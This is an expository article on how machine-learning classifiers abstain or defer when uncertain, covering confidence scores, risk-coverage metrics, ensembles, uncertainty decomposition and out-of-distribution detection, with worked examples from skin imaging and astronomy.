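# Abstention in AI classifiers: declining to answer on grounds of uncertainty, anomaly, novelty or cost

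## What it means for a classifier to abstain

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A spam filter sorts messages into spam and not spam, and a diagnostic program may sort photographs of skin into melanoma (a dangerous cancer) and benign moles. Developers usually build classifiers by machine learning, which means they fit a model to labelled examples, called the training data, and then run it on new inputs. An ordinary classifier returns one of its labels for every input, even a blurred photograph, a photograph of a kitchen table, or a photograph of a mole on which two dermatologists would disagree.

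A classifier that can abstain has the option of giving no answer. The system may then fall back on a safe default, or it may defer, handing the case to a named person or another decision-maker. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, compare abstaining to a doctor with contradictory test results holding back from a diagnosis, perhaps to order more tests. Abstaining differs from refusal, where a system declines because a policy forbids the answer, however sure the system may be of it. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, long before current neural networks.

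### From scores to a decision

Most current classifiers are neural networks. For an input x the network computes one number per class, the logit zₖ, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier's prediction, h(x), is the class with the largest value. For example, a hypothetical melanoma classifier might give one photograph a logit of 2.0 for "benign" and 0.5 for "melanoma". Softmax turns these into 0.82 and 0.18, so the prediction is "benign". Because the exponential grows fast, small changes in the logits change the output a lot. Raising the "benign" logit from 2.0 to 3.0 increases its softmax value from 0.82 to 0.92.

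To abstain, the system also needs a confidence score, s(x), a number that should be high when the prediction is right. The most common choice is the largest softmax value, called the softmax response or maximum softmax probability. It looks like a probability, which is misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their network's wrong answers had an average probability of 80%.

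An abstaining system can use badly calibrated scores because it needs only their order. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) separates calibration from ranking for this reason. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the system is right, so answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Ranking requires only that, of any two inputs, the one with the lower score is more likely to be misclassified. Scores can be badly calibrated and still rank inputs well, and rescaling them without changing their order does not change which inputs the system answers at a given rate of abstention.

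A threshold τ turns the ranking into a decision. With ∅ standing for "no answer", the whole system is a function m that returns either a label or ∅:

m(x) = h(x) if s(x) ≥ τ  
m(x) = ∅ if s(x) < τ

The rejector is the part of the system that decides between the two lines. Here it consists of the score and the threshold, though other rejectors exist. Developers set τ using labelled examples held out of training, since scores on the training data may be too high. If they want the system to answer 90% of inputs, they set τ at the tenth percentile of the held-out scores. They may instead set a maximum error rate and have the system answer as many inputs as that allows, or, following Chow, assign a penalty to each declined case.

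### Where the rejector sits

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three designs by the information available to the rejector when a new input arrives.

A separate filter uses only the input to determine whether to pass it on to the predictor. Developers can put such a filter in front of any classifier, including one they bought and cannot alter, and it saves computation on the inputs it stops. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a health-care system whose filter withholds predictions for patients younger than those in the training data. However, such a filter has no access to the predictor's mistakes. In front of a classifier for moles, it can stop a photograph of a kitchen table, but it cannot detect when the classifier is uncertain about an ordinary-looking mole.

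A dependent rejector reads the predictor's output, as in the formula above. It too can extend an existing classifier, and it can catch the mole that the classifier cannot clearly assign to one class. But it is only as reliable as the score, so if the network gives a wrong prediction a high score, the rejector lets the error through. Developers also usually train the predictor first and add the rejector afterwards, so part of the predictor's training goes to inputs that the system will later decline.

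In an integrated model, one network learns to predict and to abstain at the same time. *SelectiveNet* (2019) is a standard example. Its shared layers feed a prediction head and a selection head, and the system answers only when the selection head's output exceeds 0.5. A third head, used only during training, learns to label all the examples. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) explains that this head keeps the shared layers from fitting only the examples on which the network is confident. Deep Gamblers, another integrated method, adds an extra class for abstention. Joint training lets prediction and abstention adapt to each other more than the two other designs do. However, it requires a purpose-built training method, and sometimes the operator must fully retrain the model to make it decline more or fewer cases.

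### Why the answer would have been wrong

Classifiers err for several reasons, and abstention does not suit them all equally.

Two classes may overlap. For example, some melanomas and some benign moles look the same in a photograph, so no classifier given only the photograph can tell them apart. Training on more photographs will not help, but a different measurement, such as a biopsy, might. Hendrickx and colleagues describe this as a case where the features do not determine the label.

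A model may also be too simple for its task. If the true boundary between two classes is curved and the model can draw only straight lines, it will misclassify cases in the same places however many examples it is trained on. A more flexible model can fix this, but it takes more computation to train, often needs more data, and is more likely to fit chance patterns in the training set.

Both of these failures occur on in-distribution inputs, which come from the same source as the training data. The others arise when the source changes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) divides such changes by their effect on the correct label. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but still belong to known classes, as when a hospital buys a different scanner, satellite pictures come from another season, or a classifier of apes and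 bears is shown a breed of ape that its training data lacked. The classifier may well get these right. Under new-class shift, the input belongs to no class in the training data, as when the ape-and-bear classifier is shown a meerkat or a house number, so any label it returns is an error. Researchers often call both kinds of change "out-of-distribution" (OOD), though many OOD tests contain only new classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

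### Measuring an abstaining system

Two quantities describe a system at a given threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers. Selective risk is the error rate on those inputs:

coverage = answered inputs / all inputs  
selective risk = wrong answers / answered inputs

Coverage and selective risk mean little separately, since a system that answers only one easy question can have a selective risk of zero. Moving the threshold from strict to lenient traces a risk-coverage curve. Geifman and colleagues plotted one for a network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, using the softmax response as the score. The network's error rate was about 29% when it answered all 10,000 test images and about 6% when it answered only the half with the highest scores.

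AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the quality of a score across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated right answers as positive and wrong ones as negative, and measured 0.93 on CIFAR-10 for a network whose wrong answers averaged 80% confidence. This is strong evidence that a score can be misleading as a probability and still be useful for ranking answers. They also used AUROC to measure how well a score separated familiar images from images in another dataset, so readers need to check which two groups a reported AUROC compares.

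AUROC also ignores how many errors the classifier makes, so a change in training that adds obvious, easily ranked mistakes can raise it. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, reflects both accuracy and ranking. Geifman and colleagues define it as the simple average of the selective risk as the system answers one more input at a time, from the most confident to the least. Lower values are better. Suppose a classifier makes five predictions which, in order of falling confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

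| Predictions answered | Latest prediction | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | right | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | wrong | 2 | 2/5 |

The mean of the last column is about 0.197. (The AUROC here is 5/6, because the right answer ranks above the wrong one in five of the six pairs.) If the score had ranked both errors last, the risks would have been 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, with a mean of 0.13, the lowest that any ranking of these five predictions can achieve. Geifman and colleagues call the difference between the two means, here about 0.067, the excess AURC.

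The average in AURC weights errors unevenly. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) rewrites AURC as a sum over errors, in which each error counts once for every coverage level that includes it. With five predictions, an error in the least confident one has a weight of 1/5, and an error in the most confident one has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28. Confident errors therefore dominate the result. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) counts this as a flaw.

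Conventions also vary between papers. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines and measures the area beneath them, which gives slightly different values from the plain average. Hendrickx and colleagues use the same four-letter abbreviation for the area under a curve of accuracy, where higher is better.

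AURC offers a rough test of whether integrated models improve abstention. Jaeger and colleagues compared the score that Deep Gamblers learns with the softmax response of an ordinary network, using test images from the same source as the training data. The learned score did worse on wildlife-camera pictures, with an AURC of 0.101 against 0.062, but better on a set of biomedical images, with 0.004 against 0.010. Joint training can therefore improve on softmax response, but it does not always do so.

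### An invented example: 1,000 photographs of skin

The melanoma classifier from above illustrates these differences, using invented figures. It has two classes, melanoma and benign mole, and receives 1,000 images. Most are ordinary, but some are ambiguous, some come from a camera not used for the training data, and some show a skin disease that belongs to neither class.

| Images | Number | Errors if the system answers all | Error rate |
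|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 880 | 18 | 2% |
| Ambiguous | 70 | 28 | 40% |
| New camera | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Disease absent from training | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Total | 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% |

With no abstention, the classifier makes 75 errors. A rejector with perfect hindsight would decline exactly those 75 images and answer the other 925 correctly. Geifman and colleagues approximate the best possible AURC at an overall error rate r as r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is about 0.003 here. Ranking the images at random would give an AURC of about 0.075, the same as the overall error rate.

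No real score will reach 0.003. If ambiguous photographs do not contain the information that separates melanoma from mole, no score based on them can tell the 28 errors from the 42 lucky answers. Rabanser and Papernot bound the distance from the perfect ranking by a sum of five terms: noise in the labels, a model too limited for the task, misordered scores, the chance variation of a finite sample, and a remainder that covers imperfect training and shifts in the data. A better score mainly reduces the misordering. So a rejector has to give up some right answers along with the wrong ones, and which ones it gives up depends on its grounds for declining.

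There are four competing views on when a classifier should decline to answer. On the uncertainty view, it should decline when its answer is doubtful, starting with the 70 ambiguous images. On the anomaly view, it should decline inputs unlike its training data, perhaps including all 30 images from the new camera, although it classifies 21 of them correctly. On the novelty view, it should decline only the 20 images that belong to no known class. On the abstention view, it should decline whenever answering would, on average, cost more than passing the case on, so the decision depends on the costs of a missed melanoma and of a dermatologist's time. The views differ on whether those 21 correct answers are worth keeping and whether a single score can detect both ambiguous moles and unknown diseases. It is also disputed whether anyone can guarantee the error rate on the remaining cases, and whether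 any of this applies to language models, which write text instead of choosing from a fixed list. A further dispute is whether handing cases to people improves the final decisions, and who bears the burden.

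## The uncertainty view: abstain when the answer is doubtful

On the uncertainty view, a system that accurately estimates its own chance of error needs no other signal to decide when to abstain. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) argues that we cannot call a system robust, safe or accountable unless it also signals when its conclusions are likely to be wrong.

In its ideal form the argument is correct. For every input x there is some probability that the classifier's prediction is right. Rabanser and Papernot call it the correctness posterior:

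η(x) = Pr(h(x) = Y | x)

Here Y is the true label. Ranking inputs by η would give the lowest expected error rate of any ranking at every coverage, whatever the reason for the doubt. In the invented example of 1,000 skin photographs, η is zero for the disease that was absent from training, so a system using this ranking would decline those images first, without a separate novelty detector. But nobody knows η, so the view depends on how closely a score that networks can produce follows it.

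### Scores from one network

The softmax response needs no extra computation, and abstaining on low scores removes most errors at first. Rabanser trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. Its error rate was 7.1% when it answered everything and 1.4% when it answered only the 70% of images with the highest scores. A stricter threshold hardly helped, since the error rate on the top 10% of images was still 1.3%. Some of the errors were among the network's most confident answers, so no sensible threshold could remove them.

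The softmax response also ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Predictive entropy takes in all of them:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy, measured in bits, is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, which for two classes gives 1 bit. Entropy and the softmax response rank inputs identically when there are two classes, but can disagree when there are more. For example, a prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that puts 0.6 on one class and 0.1 on each of four others has about 1.77 bits. An entropy threshold would therefore decline the second prediction first, even though, if the probabilities are accurate, it is right 60% of the time and the first only 50%. For someone who only wants fewer errors, the softmax response is the better score. Entropy's main advantage is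 that it can be divided into parts with different meanings when there are several networks to compare.

Temperature scaling is the usual repair for scores that are misleading as probabilities. It divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Developers choose the T that best fits held-out examples. A value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With T = 2, the photograph that got 0.82 for "benign" gets 0.68. The predicted class never changes, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order.

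Temperature scaling does little for abstention. It can change the ranking of inputs only when there are three or more classes. For example, at T = 1 an input with logits 5, 4 and −5 has a softmax response of 0.73, and one with logits 5, 3 and 3 has a softmax response of 0.79. At T = 2 the responses are 0.62 and 0.58, so the order is reversed. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that this happens too rarely to matter much, since temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking in their experiments. They note that earlier work disagreed. Zhu and colleagues argued in 2022 that calibration may make abstention worse, and Galil and colleagues found in 2023 that temperature scaling can improve it. Calibration does matter when the threshold is a probability, for instance when a hospital wants an answer only if it is at least 95% likely to be right. But a better ranking needs new information about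 the input, usually obtained by consulting more than one network.

### Scores from several networks

If several reasonably accurate networks give the same photograph different labels, at least one of them is wrong. The softmax values of a single network may not reflect this disagreement at all. Methods that use disagreement differ in how they obtain the networks and how much computation that takes.

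Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network does not come to depend on any of them. Developers using Monte Carlo dropout leave it on after training. The system runs each input through the network many times, with different units off each time, averages the softmax outputs and takes the largest average as its score. Training takes no more computation than usual, but fifty passes take fifty times the computation of one. The gain can be small. In *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (2022), a system held to a 1% error rate on CIFAR-10 could answer 79.1% of images with the softmax response and 79.9% with Monte Carlo dropout.

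A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. The system again averages the softmax outputs and takes the largest value as its confidence. Disagreement between the networks lowers this value. If one network gives "benign" 0.95 and another gives it 0.15, the average is 0.55. Each extra network requires another full training run and another pass for each input. Rabanser's ensembles had ten networks.

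Rabanser and his co-authors proposed a cheaper source of disagreement. Developers commonly save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints. If many of these copies give an input a different label from the finished network, especially late in training, the final label is less trustworthy. For T checkpoints, the score is

g(x) = Σₜ (t/T)ᵏ aₜ(x)

where aₜ is 1 if checkpoint t disagrees with the final label and 0 if it agrees. A high value here means doubt, so the system abstains when g exceeds the threshold. The weight (t/T)ᵏ makes late disagreements count for more. With ten checkpoints and k = 2, an input on which only checkpoints 1 and 2 disagree with the final label scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If the disagreement comes at checkpoints 8 and 9, the score is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. Values of k between 1 and 3 worked best in Rabanser's tests, and ten checkpoints were enough as long as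 the system declined no more than 30 to 50% of its inputs.

One of Rabanser's toy experiments shows where the extra information comes from. He drew two clouds of 1,000 points, one for each class, and trained a linear classifier to separate them. When the clouds were far apart, both the softmax response and the checkpoint score worked. As he moved them together, the softmax response stayed high over large parts of the plane, falling only in a narrow band between the classes. But the boundary kept jumping between training steps, and the checkpoint score was high in the regions it crossed.

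He then compared the methods on four sets of photographs, averaging over five runs. Each pair of numbers below is the selective risk in percent, first at 90% coverage and then at 50%.

| Images | No abstention | Softmax response | Checkpoints | Ensemble | Ensemble with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1 | 3.6 / 1.4 | 3.5 / 0.2 | 3.2 / 0.3 | 3.3 / 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.9 | 21.8 / 7.1 | 19.6 / 5.4 | 19.8 / 5.2 | 18.9 / 5.1 |
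| Food101 (dishes) | 18.9 | 14.7 / 2.7 | 14.3 / 1.7 | 13.8 / 1.8 | 13.3 / 1.5 |
| StanfordCars (car models) | 22.4 | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.7 / 3.0 | 16.3 / 3.6 | 16.3 / 2.9 |

Checkpoints roughly match the ensemble with one training run instead of ten. But at 90% coverage, the best method improves on the softmax response by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100. The relative gains are larger when the system abstains more often. At 50% coverage on CIFAR-10, checkpoints cut the error rate from 1.4% to 0.2%. A clinic that automates only the clearest half of its cases would therefore benefit more than one that automates 90% of them.

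Rabanser explains the similar results by saying that both methods sample networks that fit the training data about equally well. Separate training runs can end in quite different solutions, while checkpoints from a single run stay around one solution. This may be why combining the methods usually works best. He also expects the checkpoint signal to weaken in very large networks, whose late checkpoints may be nearly identical, and when the data change during training, because the early checkpoints then reflect a different task.

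### Two kinds of doubt

An ensemble's average hides why it is unsure. Aleatoric uncertainty is doubt that remains however much data of the same kind anyone collects, as with a mole whose photograph fits both diagnoses. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data or knowledge to settle on one model. Entropy gives a way of separating them. For M networks with outputs p₁ to p_M and average output p̄,

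H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions, which researchers interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network. It is zero when all the networks give the same output and grows as their outputs diverge, so it is used as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

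Suppose two networks classify a mole as melanoma or benign. If both give each class 50%, their average is also 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is 1 bit as well, so the mutual information is zero and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If instead one network gives melanoma 100% and the other gives benign 100%, the average is still 50/50 with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is zero, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. The softmax response of the average is 0.5 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Most real cases are mixed. If one network gives 90/10 and the other 50/50, the total uncertainty is 0.88 bits, of which 0.73 are aleatoric and 0.15 epistemic.

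The formula describes only the networks in the ensemble, including their mistakes. If both networks are certain that a melanoma is benign, both terms are zero. If both say 50/50 because they have seen few moles of that kind, the formula counts their doubt as aleatoric, even though more data would remove it. On at least one benchmark, researchers could not tell the two estimates apart.

### Acting on the kind of doubt

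The split is attractive because more training data can reduce epistemic doubt, while aleatoric doubt calls for a second opinion or a different test. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) builds a routing scheme for text classifiers on this idea. A concept bottleneck model first rates an input on attributes that people can understand, then computes the label from those ratings. "Credal" means that each rating is a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In the paper's main test, restaurant reviews are rated on food, service, ambiance and noise, then labeled positive, neutral or negative.

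The system has five small prediction modules, called heads, that share one language model and each rate every attribute. The lowest and highest ratings form the range, and the variance among the five is the epistemic uncertainty score. A separate head produces the aleatoric uncertainty score. The researchers trained it on human disagreement, drawing on the restaurant data, where annotators had marked 52% of the attribute labels "unknown". The aleatoric score therefore predicts what people would find unclear and is not calculated with the entropy formula.

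Cutting both scores at their medians gives four groups, each with its own recommended action.

| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Action | Accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Automate | 78.8% | "The service was fantastic and the food was very good." |
| High | Low | Collect more data | 56.6% | "Lobster Mac & Cheese is incredible. Service was terrible." |
| Low | High | Human review | 85.7% | "Disappointing." |
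| High | High | Abstain | 65.3% | "Been there many times." |

These accuracies support only half of the scheme. High epistemic scores do mark errors, since accuracy is more than 20 points lower in those groups than in the corresponding low groups. But accuracy is higher when aleatoric scores are high, and the system is most accurate on the group it sends to people. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that people should see those reviews anyway, because readers may legitimately disagree about them. That may be a good reason to consult someone, but it is unrelated to avoiding errors. A system designed only for accuracy would automate that group first and decline the mixed reviews. A likely explanation for the group's high accuracy is that the annotators were unsure about the attributes and not the label. For example, the review "Disappointing." is clearly negative but gives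 no information about the food or the noise.

The scores vary widely in how well they track what they are meant to measure. In a mid-sized version of the system, the rank correlation between the epistemic score and errors was 0.29 on the restaurant reviews but only 0.07 on a set of comments with 28 emotion labels. The aleatoric score's correlation with the share of annotators who answered "unknown" was 0.79. When the researchers replaced the human labels with an entropy-based training signal, that correlation fell to 0.41. Without records of human disagreement, then, a system's score is a much weaker indicator of what people find ambiguous.

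Mukherjee and colleagues also tested how much human help would improve accuracy, by replacing the most uncertain attribute ratings with the correct ones. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, correcting the ratings with the highest aleatoric scores raised accuracy by 19.1 points, while correcting those with the highest epistemic scores raised it by 2.1. They conclude that a limited budget for human input should go to ratings with high aleatoric uncertainty. The evidence is thin, because SST-2 has no record of annotator disagreement and a language model supplied its attribute labels. The gains on the restaurant reviews were 18.7 and 6.4 points, but the paper describes correcting the top five attributes in a dataset that has only four.

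### Far from the training data

All of this assumes that a classifier's scores reflect doubt when they should. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, are almost always highly confident on inputs far from their training data.

The reason is their building block, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* explains that a network of ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a last region and stays there. The gap between the top logit and the others then almost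 always grows in proportion to distance. If the gap between two classes is 0.5 at distance 1, the softmax response is 0.62. At distance 10 the gap is 5 and the response is 0.993, even though no training example is nearby. Temperature scaling only delays this, because the gap divided by T still grows without limit. An ensemble has the same problem if its members happen to favour the same class.

Pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, so a photograph cannot be infinitely far from the training data. For such bounded inputs, Hein and colleagues proposed a different training method. Developers also train the network on inputs from outside the training data, search near each one for the point where the network is most confident, and penalise that confidence. This greatly reduced confidence far from the data while keeping the error rate on the original task about the same. But it also brings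 the uncertainty view closer to the anomaly view, since the network now learns when to give low confidence from examples of unfamiliar inputs.

Defenders of the uncertainty view can reply that a Bayesian network fixes the overconfidence without such examples. An ordinary network has a single value for each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while a Bayesian network has a probability distribution over them. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that a bell-shaped distribution over the weights is enough, even when developers use an approximation that needs little compute and apply it only to the last layer. Far from the training data, a small uncertainty about a weight becomes a large uncertainty about the logit, which keeps the confidence down.

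Later that year, the same researchers qualified the result in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020). The variance of the output grows only with the square of the distance, so its standard deviation grows in proportion to distance, just as the logit gap does. Confidence therefore levels off instead of falling to chance, and the level can still be far too high. Under a common approximation, if the logit gap grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, confidence settles at 0.83 when the standard deviation also grows by 0.5 per unit, and above 0.999 when it grows by 0.1. Their remedy adds a component whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, which drives confidence down to chance far from the data. It doesn't affect predictive performance near the data, and developers can add it to an already trained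 Bayesian network with little extra computation.

With that addition, the reply answers the mathematical objection, but it helps the skin clinic much less. A photograph of the unknown disease is still a photograph of skin, perhaps closer to the training images than some unusual moles are, so a guarantee about extreme distances does not cover it. Rabanser himself wrote in 2025 that confidence estimates can become unreliable when the data shift, so that a system abstains too often or answers inputs it should decline. His checkpoint score did help to separate CIFAR images from photographs of house numbers, but he calls this evidence preliminary. Some critics argue that epistemic uncertainty cannot identify OOD inputs at all.

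## The anomaly view: abstain when the input is unlike the training data

On the anomaly view, a prediction deserves trust only where there was training data. To check this without using the classifier, developers fit a second model to the training inputs, ignoring the labels. The system abstains when this model gives an input a low density, because the classifier probably saw too few examples like it to learn a reliable decision. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1994 paper by Bishop for the idea.

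An anomaly check doesn't need a record of the classifier's mistakes, which helps because nobody can collect mistakes on unforeseen inputs. It can also work when the classifier is confidently wrong. A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. This doesn't measure p(x), how common such inputs were in training, so it can be 99% for "benign" on a kind of photograph that never occurred in training.

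Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. If p⁺ is the density of normal data, the anomalies are the set

A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ}

for some small threshold τ. This is useful only if normal data occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, which the field assumes.

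The definition covers more than foreign objects. Among pictures of cats, a dog is an anomaly in the strict sense, but Ruff and colleagues point out that the same methods also pick out a rare breed of cat. A detector for skin photographs may therefore decline an unusual mole that the classifier would have got right. (Open-set recognition, by contrast, aims to reject only inputs from unknown classes.)

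### Densities, boundaries and reconstructions

The most direct method is to estimate p⁺. A kernel density estimator places a small bump on every training example and adds the bumps up, so the total is low where examples are sparse. This works when each input consists of only a handful of measurements. But the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and even a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

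Estimating the whole density is also more than the task requires, since the system only has to know which side of one threshold an input is on. One-class methods look for that boundary directly. Support vector data description, for example, finds a small ball around the training data, with centre c and radius R, by minimising

R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ max(0, ‖xᵢ − c‖² − R²)

The first term keeps the ball small, and the second adds a penalty for each of the n training examples left outside it. The setting ν, between 0 and 1, is an upper limit on the share left outside. A ball is a poor fit for most real datasets, so Deep SVDD first passes the inputs through a neural network and fits the ball to the network's outputs. Training then has a trivial solution, in which the network sends every input to the same point and the ball shrinks to nothing. Developers have to prevent this, for instance by restricting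 the network's architecture.

Reconstruction methods compress an input and then try to restore it. An autoencoder, for example, is a network with a narrow middle layer, trained to reproduce normal examples. Its anomaly score is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² between the input and the copy. This score detects unfamiliar inputs only if the network copies them badly, and it can copy some of them well. Suppose the training points all lie near the origin on the line where both coordinates are equal, and the method compresses a point by projecting it onto that line. The point (1, −1) comes back as (0, 0), with an error of 2. The point (100, 100) comes back unchanged, with an error of 0, although it is much farther from the data.

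An isolation forest splits the data at random values of random features until each point is alone. Points that need few splits are probably outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) fit such a forest to a classifier's softmax outputs on held-out images. This is easy to add to an existing classifier, but it loses much of what distinguishes the anomaly view, because the forest can't separate a foreign image from an ordinary one if the network gives both the same outputs.

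### Distance in learned features

Comparing raw pixels works poorly because, as Ruff and colleagues note, a white cat can be closer in pixels to a white dog than to other cats. Many detectors therefore compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes for each input shortly before it picks a class. The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance from a new embedding to its k closest training embeddings, where k is often around ten.

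The Mahalanobis distance allows for the shape of the data. For an embedding e, with μ the mean of the training embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix (which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together), it is

d(e) = √((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ))

For example, two features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at an ordinary straight-line distance of 1.41 from the mean. For the first, d² = (1 + 1 − 1.6)/0.36 = 1.11, so d is 1.05. For the second, d² = (1 + 1 + 1.6)/0.36 = 10, so d is 3.16. The second point is much more anomalous because its features move in opposite directions. If the data follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, 57% of normal points have a larger d than (1, 1), and only 0.7% have a larger d than (1, −1). Ranking inputs from smallest to largest d is the same as ranking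 them from highest to lowest density under a fitted Gaussian. With several classes, developers often fit one Gaussian per class and use the smallest distance.

The energy score uses the classifier's logits:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Energy-based models set the density proportional to exp(−E(x)), so high energy means low density. The constant of proportionality is usually impossible to compute, but it is the same for every input, so it does not affect their ranking. Energy keeps information that softmax discards. Logits of 2.0 and 0.5 give the same softmax values as logits of 12.0 and 10.5, but the energies are −2.2 and −12.2. However, there is no reason to expect ordinary classifier training to make energy track density, because adding the same amount to all of an input's logits leaves the softmax values, and therefore the training loss, unchanged.

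### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

All these scores can be computed from normal data alone. Outlier exposure drops that restriction. Developers collect a large set of other data, such as photographs from the web, and train the classifier to be undecided about it. Diers and Pigorsch give the loss as

E_in[L(f(x), y)] + λ E_out[H(f(x), U)]

The first term is the usual classification loss averaged over the training data. The second is the cross-entropy H between the classifier's output and the uniform distribution U, averaged over the outside data and weighted by λ. With two classes, the cross-entropy is 0.69 for an output of 50/50 on an outside image and 2.31 for an output of 99/1.

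Outlier exposure resembles the training against overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proposed, but does not search for the worst point near each outside example. Ruff and colleagues report that it can greatly improve detection in some domains. They rank artificial noise as the least informative kind of outside example, followed by unrelated real data and then expert-confirmed true anomalies. The anomalies that appear in use may resemble none of these examples. In Diers and Pigorsch's tests on five sets of images, outlier exposure left the error rate on the original task almost unchanged, though other researchers have measured a loss of accuracy.

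### Setting the threshold from normal data

Developers can choose a threshold without having seen a single anomaly. They decide what share of normal inputs they are willing to decline, the false-alarm rate α, and take the matching percentile of the scores on held-out normal examples. With 1,000 such photographs and α = 5%, the 50 strangest exceed the threshold. The same scores also give each new input a p-value:

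p = (held-out scores at least as high as the new one + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of held-out examples. If 30 of 1,000 held-out photographs score at least as high as the new one, p is 31/1,001, or about 0.03, and a system with α = 5% declines it.

This fixes only one of the two error rates. In the invented skin clinic, 950 of the 1,000 photographs come from the old camera and show a known condition, so a 5% false-alarm rate means declining about 48 of them. That rate does not determine how many of the 20 photographs of the unknown disease the system will catch, or how many of the 30 from the new camera it will decline. Raising α catches more anomalies but also causes more false alarms. Ruff and colleagues suggest a high α where missing an anomaly has serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis, and a low one for monitoring systems that process a constant stream of data. The calculation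 also assumes that the held-out examples are normal and that what counts as normal does not change.

### A blazar that six networks misread

The best recent case for a separate anomaly score comes from astronomy. In *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026) present a classifier for transients, which are short-lived events in the sky such as exploding stars. ASTRANet reads a spectrum, the brightness of an object at each wavelength, and assigns it to one of seven classes. It averages the outputs of six networks and also computes sixteen anomaly scores, which another model combines into one. For testing, they kept 289 spectra from eleven rare classes out of the classifier's ordinary training.

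One of them came from a blazar, a galaxy whose central black hole drives a jet of matter almost straight at Earth. All six networks classified it as a cataclysmic variable, a star pulling gas from a companion. Their average confidence was 92.7%, slightly below the 95% or more typical of real cataclysmic variables but far from low enough to raise an alarm. The networks also barely disagreed, with a standard deviation of only 4.9 points, so the ensemble gave little sign of an anomaly. The combined anomaly score gave the spectrum a p-value of 0.046, just enough for an alarm at the 5% level.

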